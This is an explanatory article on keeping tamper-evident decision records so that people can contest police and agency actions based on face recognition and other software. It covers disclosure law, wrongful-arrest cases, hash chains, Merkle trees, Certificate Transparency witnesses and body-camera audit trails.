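# Tamper-evident records for contesting AI-assisted enforcement actions

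## What a decision record is and what it has to prove

Police forces, benefits agencies and other public bodies now act on the output of software. A face-matching system identifies a possible suspect, a camera network reports where a car has been, and a statistical model marks a benefit claim as probable fraud. Any of these can lead to an enforcement action, meaning an official step against a person, such as a stop, an arrest, a charge, a fine, a debt notice or a finding of fraud. That person can contest the software's role only if someone kept an account of it. A decision record is everything kept about one AI-assisted decision: the input, the version of the system, the output, what the official saw and did, and any later changes. The subject draws on criminal procedure, which governs what prosecutors must hand over, and computer security, which supplies methods for detecting altered files.

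### An arrest that began with a face search

In an invented case, a man steals $900 worth of razor blades from a pharmacy. The manager cannot export the security video, so an officer photographs the monitor with her phone and emails the photo to an analyst at the county sheriff's office. The analyst brightens and crops it, then searches it against several million driver's licence photos. The system returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches, with forty faces on it. The analyst picks the top face and replies, "91% match to Paul Whitlock." The officer puts Whitlock's photo in a line-up with five others, the cashier chooses him, a judge signs a warrant, and Whitlock, who has never been in the shop, goes to jail. The police report attributes the identification to "investigative means".

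To contest this, Whitlock's lawyer would need to know:

- which image the analyst searched (a frame of the video, the phone photo or the brightened crop);
- which system, which version of it and which database the analyst used;
- who ran the search, and how many times;
- what came back, meaning all forty faces and their scores;
- what the officer saw, the whole list or one name and one number;
- what anyone changed afterwards in the image, the log or the report.

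The similarity score needs the most explaining. It measures how close two faces are once the software has turned each into a string of numbers. Agencies often call it a confidence score, but it is not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. At least 39 of the 40 candidates are the wrong man. If the thief has no photo in the database, all 40 are wrong, and the top candidate may still score 91.

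Something very like this may have happened to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. The following account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) filed for him by the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, and consists of allegations, not findings. An officer photographed a computer screen showing footage of a man who had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. A sergeant at the sheriff's office searched what were probably those photos and reported "a 93% match on facial features", without passing on the number of candidates or the other candidates' scores. The investigating officer then telephoned Dillon, who denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer never documented the call. He also requested a licence plate search, which found neither of Dillon's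 two vehicles in the county around the date of the incident, and he left the result out of the warrant application. A deputy arrested Dillon about eight months after the call, and he spent a night in jail before the criminal case collapsed.

Dillon's case also included a line-up, in which a restaurant manager picked him with complete certainty. The ACLU argues that this repeated the software's error and did not independently confirm the match. It says the software picks a man because he resembles the culprit, and officers pick the other photos because they resemble that man, so he will nearly always be the closest face to the one the witness remembers. A judge can see that the line-up depended on the software's match from the candidate list and the dates, but not from "93% match" and "positive line-up" alone.

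### Logs, custody and disclosure

A query record is the log entry for one search, showing who ran it, when, what they searched for, in which database and for what stated reason. An audit log is a running list of actions in a system, kept so that others can check them. Neither would normally capture the officer's side of the Whitlock case (the email with one name in it and the decision to order a line-up), so a decision record has to cover more than a query record.

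Chain of custody is the documented history of who held, copied or changed an item of evidence. The definition in *Chain of Custody*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, includes each person who handled the item and the date, time and purpose of each transfer. For the pharmacy picture, the chain would run from the shop's recorder to the officer's phone to the analyst's computer, with a note that the picture was brightened and cropped.

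Discovery is the process by which a party to a case obtains material that the other side holds. In US criminal cases, prosecutors also have a constitutional duty to disclose certain evidence, in addition to the ordinary discovery rules. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they suppress evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. The duty applies "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution", as quoted in FindLaw's *Brady v. Maryland Case Summary*.

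The Brady duty works only if somebody can tell whether the evidence is favourable, though, and a Maryland robbery case shows the problem. In February 2023 a man took about $200 from a phone shop in Rockville, and a face search on a still from the shop's cameras led police to Craig Johnson. His lawyers heard of the search eight days before trial, nearly a year after they had asked for discovery. They then received a three-page email. Prosecutors could not name the software and had no information on whether it had returned any other candidates. On appeal, Nazarian (2025), in *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland*, wrote for the court that the state had supplied too little about the search for the judges to determine whether the information would have helped Johnson. The Brady claim did not succeed, and Johnson won on the ordinary discovery rules instead.

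Prosecutors in that case also made the argument that police most often make about face searches, that the search was only a lead the jury would never hear about, so its details did not matter. The court rejected this because only the face search had connected Johnson to the robbery. Police watched his house, searched it and arrested him because of that result. The opinion is unreported, so other Maryland courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it. Its reasoning seems right, because police who follow a wrong lead end up looking for reasons to believe it.

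Records also matter more for software than for people because a lawyer can ask a witness how good the light was and whether she hesitated, but cannot question a face-matching system. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), a book chapter on criminal trials, concludes that disclosure before trial must partly replace cross-examination when the evidence comes from a machine. Prosecutors often have to hand over a witness's earlier statements, so the chapter proposes that they also hand over a machine's earlier output, such as every previous run of DNA software on a sample or every fingerprint that a database returned as a possible match.

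### Hashes and digital signatures

Suppose the sheriff's office does produce a candidate list. Whitlock's lawyer has to decide whether it is the same list the analyst saw, which is the part of the problem mathematics can help with.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same 64 characters, and even the smallest change produces a hash that looks unrelated. For example, the hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added at the end, the hash begins ef537f25.

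Now suppose the face-search system hashes the forty-name list at the moment of the search and sends the hash to the clerk of the local court. Months later, the sheriff's office hands over a list with one name on it. The lawyer's expert hashes that file and finds that the result differs from the clerk's copy, so the file is not the one the system produced. The clerk learns nothing about the forty people, because in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the list. A mismatch does not show what changed or who changed it, and an innocent act such as saving a photo in a different format will also produce one.

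The clerk's copy of the hash is essential because, if the only copy were stored with the file on the sheriff's server, anyone who edited the file could compute a new hash and overwrite the old one.

A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. An outsider without the private key cannot forge a result from the sheriff's office, but the office can still write a new list and sign that one instead, even with a false date. Hash chains and Merkle trees address this weakness by binding many entries together so that nobody can swap one unnoticed, provided that somebody outside the agency holds a copy of the combined hash.

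A record that uses such methods is tamper-evident, meaning that its design lets others detect alteration. People can still alter it.

### Four properties that come apart

Hashes and signatures protect a record's integrity, meaning that its existing entries have not changed since they were written. Calling a log "cryptographically secure" can suggest much more than that. Three other properties matter just as much to the accused, and a record that lacks any one of the four can fail them.

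In the first hypothetical case, the record lacks only integrity. The analyst logged every search, described each one accurately and sent the lawyer the file within a week, but someone changed Whitlock's place on the list from seventeenth to first before the file was sent. The lawyer has a prompt and complete account but no way of knowing that the ranking is false.

Completeness means that the record contains every event it should. Suppose the analyst searched the photo three times, first as it was, then brightened, then brightened and cropped, and the log holds only the last search. The lawyer has that entry, and it is genuine and accurate, but it doesn't show that the first two searches ranked a different man first. Omitting the telephone call that Dillon describes would be the same kind of failure, because a judge could not tell from the unaltered file that the suspect had mentioned a scar.

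A decision record also has to prove that what people entered in it is true, and no cryptographic method can do this. Suppose an officer writes that day that she compared the two faces carefully before ordering the line-up, when in fact she never opened the attachment. The system can hash and sign her statement, keep it for ten years and give it to the defence on request, but the statement will still be false. The best remedy is a second source that the officer does not control, such as an automatic log of which files she opened and when.

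The last of the four failures is lack of access. Whitlock's record may be complete, accurate and untouched on a server in the sheriff's office while his lawyer, who has read only the words "investigative means", does not know there is a record to ask for. This seems to be the most common of the four failures, at least for face searches in the United States. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from police departments in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. EPIC, a US privacy group, says officers do use the phrase "investigative means". Sometimes the judge is not told either. According to the ACLU of Ohio, Cleveland police applied for a warrant to search a murder suspect's home without revealing that a face search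 had led them to him.

### Who wants the record, and who objects

The accused wants everything about one case, early. A supervisor wants less detail about each case but more cases, to spot misuse such as an officer searching for an ex-partner. A court wants enough to decide whether a warrant or an arrest was lawful, and may soon need more than it used to. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a suit against a detective go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest that rests only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. Applying that rule requires a record of what other evidence the detective had. Regulators want records of the searches that never led to a prosecution, since no defence lawyer will look at those. The public mostly wants to know which systems the police use,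 how often and for what.

Privacy is the most awkward objection, because the people it protects are as innocent as Whitlock. His lawyer wants the other 39 faces because one of them might be the thief, but at least 38 of them are uninvolved people with driver's licences. A judge could reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by showing the faces only to the lawyer. The objection that disclosure could harm open investigations is strong against publishing a live search log, which would warn suspects, but weak against giving Whitlock his own entry once he is under arrest.

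Companies that sell the software claim that their code is a trade secret. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* argues that this claim should not keep a defendant from inspecting code that is material to the case, and gives the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine, as an example of what inspection can find. An expert found 19,500 errors in the machine's code and thought that nine of them could affect a reading. The court admitted the readings because he could not say with reasonable certainty that an error had changed the result in that case, but it ordered changes to the program. The chapter also argues that running the software with different inputs may be as useful as reading its code, and a company can allow that without publishing anything. Most of what Whitlock needs (the image, the list, the email) is not the vendor's secret.

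One compromise is to give different people different parts of the record, as the Maryland General Assembly's face recognition act, *Criminal Procedure* (2024), does. Prosecutors must tell the accused that police used the technology, name each system and database, and hand over all results "that led to further investigative action". The public gets yearly totals of searches, with the type of crime behind each one. The attorney general, prosecutors and the public defender can get the files behind each agency's annual audit on request, but the agency may destroy those files three years after the audit. A police lawyer could read the wording about results to cover Whitlock's photo and none of the other 39.

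Few states go even this far, according to the Policing Project's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its model statute would require police to note in their reports any use of AI, so that prosecutors have the information to pass on. Montana does require disclosure "in a timely manner prior to trial", under Montana Code Annotated's *Disclosure to criminal defendants* (2023). That helps, but a defendant may have to decide whether to plead guilty long before trial.

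### Six questions for any decision record

The same questions apply to a face search, a police report that software drafted and a demand to repay a benefit.

1. Did someone, or the system itself, record the step at the time? An account that an officer writes after a complaint arrives is a recollection.
2. Is the record complete? It should include the failed searches, the discarded candidates and the earlier drafts.
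3. Can anyone outside the agency detect a change? A hash that only the agency holds does not count.
4. Does the record show what the official saw? Forty candidates on the analyst's screen can become one name in the officer's inbox.
5. Can the affected person get the record in time to use it? Johnson's lawyers had eight days and three pages.
6. What happens if the record is missing? The trial judge offered Johnson a postponement, which would have kept him in jail to wait for the same trial with the same three pages. The appeal court reversed, and it warned that to accept so empty a remedy would reward the state for failing to keep the information.

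## How a tamper-evident log works

Sending the court clerk a hash of one candidate list protects only that list. A sheriff's office may run thousands of face searches a year, and the defence also needs to know whether anyone has removed a search from the record. A tamper-evident log binds its entries together, so an outsider who holds one short hash can detect a change to any of them.

The standard working example is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The same mathematics would work just as well for a log of face searches, but that log would need different readers.

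### What Certificate Transparency was for, and what it caught

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a file that ties the bank's web address to a public key and is signed by an organisation called a certification authority. Browsers trust many of these authorities, and any one of them can sign a certificate for any website. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a post by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that break-in prompted Certificate Transparency.

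*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes a system in which certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and browsers reject any certificate that arrives without proof of submission. An authority can still sign a bad certificate, but a bank, for example, can find it by searching the logs for its own name.

In September 2015 a Symantec-owned certificate authority signed a pre-certificate for google.com, which is a binding announcement that it would issue the certificate itself. Google had not requested one, and its staff spotted the entry in the logs (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, 2015). Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs (Sleevi, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*,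 2015). Symantec audited itself again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

Although Symantec held all the internal records, its first count was too low by a factor of more than a hundred. Outsiders exposed the error using only a partial log, because Chrome then required logging only for the most heavily vetted type of certificate. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

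### A hash chain, and how to cut its tail off

Go back to the sheriff's office that searched for the pharmacy thief. Say its system has logged eight searches, e1 to e8, and the one that produced Paul Whitlock is e6. In a hash chain, the program hashes each entry together with the previous hash. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end:

```
c0 = 000...0
c1 = H(c0 ‖ e1)
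c2 = H(c1 ‖ e2)
 ...
c8 = H(c7 ‖ e8)
```

Every value depends on everything before it, so an edit to e6 changes c6, c7 and c8. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) uses the same method for audit records in settings such as clinical trials. It proves that two different lists cannot produce the same final hash unless somebody finds two inputs that share a hash, which nobody is known to have done for SHA-256.

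Like a single hash, the chain offers little protection if it stays inside the office, because an employee who edits e6 can recompute c6, c7 and c8 in less than a second.

Deleting entries from the end, known as tail truncation, is easier still because the employee doesn't have to recompute anything. She removes e6, e7 and e8 and leaves c1 to c5 unchanged. The remaining links still check, because c5 doesn't depend on any later entry. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge this weakness in the hash-chained audit list of *PerceptFence*, their prototype privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen. The list detects edits to the remaining entries, but it cannot prove that none are missing from the end.

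If the court clerk holds c8, both tricks fail, because neither the edited list nor the shortened one produces that value. But the clerk's value has to be recent. If the latest one the clerk holds is c5, the office can drop Whitlock's search without contradicting it.

Checking a single entry in a chain also takes a lot of data. To test e6 against c8, Whitlock's expert needs c5, e6, e7 and e8, and the last two are searches for other people. The office could keep the contents of entries private by chaining their hashes instead, but the expert would still need a hash for every later entry. For an early entry in a log of four million, those hashes come to about 130 megabytes.

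### A tree with eight entries

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces the work needed to check a log. The program hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains.

```
                       root
                /                \
          h1234                    h5678
         /     \                  /     \
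      h12       h34            h56       h78
     /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
    |    |    |    |         |    |    |    |
    e1   e2   e3   e4        e5   e6   e7   e8
```

Here h6 is the hash of e6, h56 is the hash of h5 joined to h6, and so on up. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the 2021 revision of the protocol, define the two kinds of hash slightly differently:

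```
entry:  H(0x00 ‖ entry)
pair:   H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)
```

The extra byte at the front prevents a forgery by ensuring that an entry and a pair never have the same hash. Without it, somebody could present the 64 bytes of h5 ‖ h6 as a log entry. Their hash would be h56, which is in the tree, so the fake entry would pass.

To show that Whitlock's search is in the log, the office gives his lawyer an inclusion proof, which consists of e6, its position and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. Her expert then

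1. hashes e6 to get h6;
2. joins h5 and h6 and hashes them to get h56;
3. joins h56 and h78 to get h5678;
4. joins h1234 and h5678 to get the root.

If the result equals the root the clerk holds, the log contained e6 in exactly this form when the office sent the clerk that root. If anyone has since moved Whitlock from seventeenth place to first, the expert gets a different h6 and therefore a different root. She learns nothing about the other seven searches except that they exist.

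Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of 8 entries (2³) needs three hashes, and a log of 4,194,304 entries (2²²) needs 22. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof for the larger log is 22 × 32 = 704 bytes, compared with 130 megabytes for the chain.

The number of entries in a real log is rarely a power of two. The protocol splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, so seven entries divide into four and three. In Laurie and colleagues' example of a seven-entry tree, most entries need three hashes and the last needs only two.

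### Proving that nothing old has changed

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log with a given root. It does not connect today's root with last month's, so somebody who rebuilt the log in between could still supply valid inclusion proofs against the new root. A consistency proof connects the two roots by showing that the old log is the unaltered beginning of the new one.

Suppose the clerk received a root when the log had six entries. Splitting six into four and two gives

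```
root6 = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56)
```

The log now has eight entries and a new root. The office sends the clerk h1234, h56 and h78. The clerk's software joins h1234 and h56 and checks that the result is the old root. It then joins h56 and h78 to get h5678, joins h1234 and h5678, and checks that the result is the new root. Because h1234 and h56 appear in both calculations, the first six entries must be the same in both logs.

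If the office had edited e6 in the meantime, its new tree would contain a different h56. No single value of h56 would then produce both the old root and the new one, so the proof would fail. It would fail in the same way if someone changed the stated reason for an old search in a plate reader log. A proof for a log of four million entries contains at most 23 hashes.

### Tree heads and witnesses

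A tree head contains the root, the number of entries and the time. The log keeper signs it and so cannot later deny having issued it. If the office signs a head for eight entries in March and a head for seven in April, anyone who has both can prove misconduct without the office's cooperation.

In Certificate Transparency, a log that accepts a certificate immediately returns a receipt, a signed timestamp that commits the log to adding the entry to the tree within a fixed period. If the entry never appears, the receipt is evidence against the log. A police system could issue the same kind of receipt for each search. The receipt would have to go to somebody outside the office, because the person with the most use for it doesn't yet know that he is a suspect. A judge could refuse any warrant application that relies on a face search but has no receipt for it, much as a browser refuses a certificate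 without one.

Even with correctly signed heads, a keeper can deceive people by keeping two logs. The office shows the state auditor a tree with three searches for the pharmacy thief and shows the court a tree with one. Each tree has a valid signed head and passes every test its audience can run. Kao proves a property he calls "non-equivocation", which rules out two different histories with the same final hash but does not stop a keeper from showing two people histories with different hashes.

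In 2013, Laurie and colleagues described Certificate Transparency logs as "untrusted" and wrote that comparing tree roots would efficiently detect a log that shows different things to different people. The 2021 text is more cautious. It warns that a log can get around the audit by showing people different things, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Comparing roots does detect such a log, but someone has to compare them, and the protocol does not define how.

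A witness is an independent party that stores or co-signs tree heads. Each time the log grows, the keeper sends the witness the new head and a consistency proof from the last head it signed. The witness checks the proof, adds its signature and keeps a copy. A court that accepts only co-signed heads knows that it is seeing the same history as the witness. The witness handles only hashes, so a university or a court in another state could serve as the witness without seeing a suspect's name.

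One witness might be careless or loyal to the office, so a court could ask for several signatures. If it requires two out of three, a single dishonest witness can still help the office present two different histories by signing one with the first honest witness and the other with the second. If it requires three out of four, any two groups of three share at least two members, so one dishonest witness is not enough.

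*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for signed evidence about the decisions of AI systems, counts a witness as independent only if it has a separate identity and a different key and the person checking the record has accepted it as independent. Abak notes that different keys are not enough, because one actor can control several. A county IT department that runs the sheriff's servers would probably not qualify as independent. Under the protocol, a witness's signature rules out truncation only up to the head it signed. If heads go out once a day, searches made since the last head are not protected from truncation unless somebody holds a receipt.

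### Where the parts came from

In the early 1990s, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked on the related problem of proving that a digital document existed on a certain date without trusting whoever stamped it. They linked each time stamp to earlier ones, so that backdating one document would mean redoing the stamps on other people's documents. Surety, a company that sold a service based on this method, later printed a hash in the *New York Times* every week, so anyone with a back issue could check the company's records against it.

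In the late 1990s Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and separately Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, asked what happens to a log after an intruder takes over the computer that writes it. Their answer is now called forward security. The computer protects each entry with a secret key, then hashes that key to get the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds key 501 but cannot reverse the hash to recover key 500. She can therefore delete old entries but cannot write convincing replacements. An auditor who kept the first key can derive the later keys from it and check the entries.

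Forward security protects the log well against someone who breaks in but poorly against its owner, because the sheriff's office could secretly keep the first key and use it to rewrite any entry. The defendant is usually worried about tampering by the office, so forward security can complement witnesses but not replace them.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach introduced the history tree in 2009. Their design assumes that nobody trusts the log keeper and that auditors keep asking for proofs. Laurie and colleagues describe their own tree as essentially the same, except in how it handles lists that don't fill it.

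### Somebody has to look

Laurie and colleagues rely on monitors, rather than the logs themselves, to detect bad certificates. Monitors are programs that read every new log entry and report the ones their owners care about. A monitor fetches the latest tree head, checks its signature, downloads the new entries and confirms that they produce the signed root.

Cloudflare, which runs logs and sells a monitoring service, missed twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of its own public service for looking up domain names. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued them between February 2024 and August 2025, apparently as internal tests, and they appeared in public logs. Cloudflare learned of them in September 2025 from a message on a public mailing list, after its staff had misfiled two private reports. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical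 addresses, and the company's routine renewals produced so many alerts that it had not switched them on for all of its domains. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes the fix, a filter that removes the certificates Cloudflare manages and leaves the unexpected ones.

Monitors would be harder to find for a police log. A website owner knows her own address and may read every log. Whitlock does not know that anyone has searched for a man who looks like him, and no police force will publish a live list of suspects for him to check. Somebody with legal access, such as a court-appointed auditor or the public defender, would have to read the entries on his behalf. That reader could check mathematically that the log is intact, but only a person who knows the cases could notice that three searches on one photo returned three different men.

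### What no proof can detect

A log cannot reveal an event that was never recorded in it. If the analyst runs the pharmacy photo through a free website on her own phone, the office's tree will still pass every check. Certificate Transparency narrows this gap because browsers reject unlogged certificates, which makes them nearly useless on the web. Most programs that look up domain names don't require certificates to be logged, which is why Cloudflare called its discovery of the 1.1.1.1 certificates "a lucky one". Fina happened to log them, and it later described their publication as a consequence of its mistake.

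A log also cannot reveal a false entry, such as the officer's signed claim to have compared two faces she never looked at. Abak's protocol limits the damage by splitting one event into four records: what the system decided, what instruction went out or came in, what someone did, and what happened as a result. Evidence for one does not count as evidence for the next. In Whitlock's case, the analyst's entry "emailed result to officer" would prove only that she reported sending it, not that the officer opened it.

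Proving that the face-matching software ran as described is a separate problem. It would require trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

Finally, the log cannot expose tampering by the office that runs it unless someone outside has kept a tree head. Without one, the office can replace and re-sign the entire log as easily as a single list, or restore an old backup and continue from there, and either version would pass every internal test. A legal duty to keep logs, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, does not by itself give anyone outside the office a tree head.

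### The moment before the record exists

Software can act on a result before saving a record of it. When a program "writes" a log entry, the operating system often holds the data in memory before storing it on disk. If the power fails in that interval, the log will have no record of a candidate list the officer has already seen. An analyst who dislikes a result could cut the power during the same interval to keep it out of the log.

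Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that makes this visible. It checks requests to an AI system against a policy and returns each decision with a signed receipt, which indicates whether the record had reached storage by then. He measured the cost on a desktop-class computer with four threads running at once:

| What the system does before answering | Typical delay | Decisions per second |
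|---|---|---|
| Decides, keeps no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Signs a record, does not wait for the disk | 142 microseconds | 27,000 |
| Signs a record and waits for the disk | 16 milliseconds | about 240 |

Waiting for the disk made the system more than a hundred times slower. That would matter a great deal to a company screening chatbot messages but should hardly matter to a sheriff's office. At 240 a second, one machine could record about 20 million searches a day, and no analyst would notice a 16-millisecond delay. These figures cover a single machine with a simple policy, and a round trip to an outside witness would add to the delay. Even so, a face-search system could reasonably save its record of a search before showing the results.

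It is harder to decide what the system should do when it fails to save a record. Beshane's prototype stops working, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering that someone would later have to explain or hide. Police would reasonably object if a full disk blocked the search for a kidnapped child. His receipts suggest a compromise, in which the search goes ahead and the officer gets a receipt marked to show that the record was not safely stored, so a defence lawyer would know to ask what happened.

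Beshane groups records into signed trees after the event, and sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Until a record is sealed, the operator can suppress it, and only someone who kept the receipt could detect this.

### Deleting people without breaking the proofs

A log that nobody can edit conflicts with the privacy of the people in it. Whitlock's candidate list contains 39 other faces, which the office ought to delete after some years. If the log entries contained those faces, deleting them would make e6 impossible to check, but keeping them forever just to keep e6 checkable would be unreasonable.

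The usual solution is to put only hashes in the log and store the contents elsewhere. The office files the candidate list in an ordinary database and enters the list's hash as e6. When it later deletes the list, e6 and the tree stay the same, every other proof still works, and the log still shows that a search took place.

However, Beshane warns that a plain hash does not make guessable data confidential. A number plate of seven letters and digits has 36⁷ possible values, about 78 billion, and a graphics card that tries a billion hashes a second would get through them all in under 80 seconds. Anyone with the log could recover the plate from its hash, even after the office had deleted the plate itself.

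The system fixes this by generating a long random number, joining it to the plate and logging a hash of the two, called a commitment. It stores the random number with the plate and deletes both at the same time. Without the random number, which is far too long to guess, nobody can test guessed plates against the log. If the office gave Whitlock's lawyer the list and its random number before the deletion, the lawyer can prove years later that her copy is genuine.

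Kao makes all log entries the same size, because a record's length can reveal something about its contents (a search that returned forty faces takes up more room than one that returned none). He also hashes each field separately. With a random number for each field, an office could disclose all forty similarity scores and withhold the faces, and the lawyer could check the scores against the log.

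Deletion still destroys evidence. If the office erases the list in the third year and Whitlock appeals in the fourth, the log will prove only that a list existed, not who was on it. The log should at least contain a second entry recording who deleted the list and under which rule, so that a court can distinguish routine disposal from improper deletion. The commitment left in the log may still count as personal data, and a cautious agency would ask its lawyers rather than assume that it doesn't.

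### Records that outlive their signatures

Signatures can become insecure over time because they rely on mathematical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve quickly. On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

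Also on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. It urged organisations to move to them faster, starting with their high-risk systems. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), NCSC says more broadly that cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to.

Both AI receipt systems described above sign with Ed25519, a widely used algorithm that a large enough quantum computer would break. Abak's protocol currently allows no other algorithm. Because the algorithms affected by the new discoveries have not been named, outsiders cannot tell whether Ed25519 is one of them.

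If somebody could forge the sheriff's signature in 2036, they could write a false log, sign a tree head for it and date it March 2026. A court would then have two heads for the same day, both apparently valid. The clerk's stored copy would show which one is genuine, because comparing two hashes does not involve the signature, and the known quantum attacks weaken hashes such as SHA-256 much less than they weaken signatures like the sheriff's. A stolen key would allow the same forgery. Under Abak's rules, once a signer's key is revoked, the records it signed earlier lose their proof of authorship, and the signer's own dates on them cannot restore it.

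Certificate Transparency has a procedure for retiring an algorithm. A log cannot change its algorithms during its life, so the operator freezes it, publishes a final signed head, and starts a new log. The old private key can then be destroyed. The frozen log stays online until its certificates have expired or appear in other logs. This suits certificates because they are short-lived (Fina's were valid for a year), but enforcement records may be needed for decades, for example if a man serving thirty years wants his candidate list in year twenty-five.

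Long-lived records therefore need renewal. While the old algorithm is still sound, the office enters the old log's final head in a new log, signs the new log's head with a post-quantum algorithm and has the witnesses co-sign it. Whitlock's lawyer then checks two short proofs, one from his search to the old head and one from the old head to the new one. A signature takes over 2,400 bytes with NIST's ML-DSA, compared with 64 for Ed25519. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is redesigning website certificates partly because each one carries several signatures. The extra bytes matter little for a log that signs one head an hour. The date of the renewal matters much more, because once forgery is possible, a new signature on an old head cannot show that the head is genuine.

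## Body camera footage

Body camera video doesn't need AI, but police departments have spent years hashing it, logging who opens it and arguing over it in court, so it shows how tamper-evident records hold up in ordinary police work. Most of the failures happen before there is a file to hash, such as when a battery dies or an officer forgets to press record.

### One recording, from the street to the court

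NYPD's *Evidence Audit Trail* (2023), an exhibit in a Queens criminal case, lists 42 numbered entries for one video of a car stop. Axon made the camera and also runs the website that stores the video.

A body camera on standby keeps about the last half minute of video in a pre-event buffer, which it constantly overwrites. When the officer presses the button twice, the camera saves the buffer and starts recording with sound. According to Entry 1, pre-event audio was disabled, so any buffered video would be silent.

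State law or department policy determines when officers must turn on their body cameras. In Colorado, *C.R.S. Section 24-31-902* requires them to record when they answer a call, enter premises to enforce the law, or approach someone to investigate a possible offence. They may turn the camera off during long breaks or to avoid recording personal information unrelated to the case.

Later the officer puts the camera in a dock, which uploads the video. According to the Queens trail, the system deleted the camera's copy and logged a checksum (a hash). It also noted, next to a field for the camera's serial number, that it had validated the video's authenticity. It then computed the hash again. The hash's label, "TREE-1024k", suggests a Merkle tree built over blocks of the file.

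The remaining entries record what people did. A sergeant and then a police officer opened and streamed the video. Officers filed it under "Arrest", "Car Stop" and "Summons", typed an annotation, attached the video to a case, detached it and attached it again. Three of these actions also reset the video's scheduled deletion date.

| Step | What can go wrong | Would the hash on arrival show it? | What would show it |
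|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | The officer never presses record, or switches the camera off | No, there is no file | Dispatch records, the camera's own log |
| Recording | The officer mutes the sound, stops early or stages a scene | No, it covers whatever the camera saved | The buffer, other cameras |
| Before upload | Someone alters or deletes the file on the camera | No, the system computes the hash later | A signature made inside the camera, the camera's log |
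| Storage | Someone alters or swaps the file | Yes | The hash |
| Retention | Someone deletes the file early, or gives it a category with a short life | No, it only identifies the missing file | The access trail |
| Redaction and release | Someone cuts a passage while blurring faces | It changes after honest and dishonest edits alike | The original |
| Copy for court | The copy is corrupt or comes from another file | Yes | The hash |

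The hash is therefore a good check for changes to the file after it arrives, provided that the police cannot rewrite the hash. Axon's server holds the hash, which is better than keeping it on the sheriff's own hard drive. But Axon sells to the police, and no entry in the audit trail shows that a court or any other outside party received a copy.

In August 2018, security consultant Josh Mitchell presented tests of five body cameras from five makers at the hacker conference DEF CON. None of the cameras digitally signed its video. On four, he could download a recording, change it and put it back without leaving a trace of the change.

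Some manufacturers have since closed that gap. Axis Communications gives each camera its own signing key, which the camera keeps in protected hardware and uses to sign video as it records. The company has extended this to its body cameras and describes the result as authentication "at the point of capture". Axon, in its catalogue entry for British public bodies, promises hash verification and says it never alters originals, but these assurances cover files only after they have arrived. A department that buys cameras without signing still has the weakness Mitchell found.

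### The soup can in Baltimore

On 24 January 2017, Baltimore officers searched an alley for drugs with their cameras recording. They found a bag of 22 capsules, left and stopped recording. According to the Maryland Court of Special Appeals' opinion in *Richard Pinheiro v. State of Maryland*, Officer Richard Pinheiro then went back alone with his camera on standby and came out with a second bag. After being reminded that he had not been recording, he returned to the alley, put the bag in a red can, pushed the can under some debris and walked out again. He then pressed record, said he was going to check the alley and retrieved the drugs, and another officer can be heard laughing.

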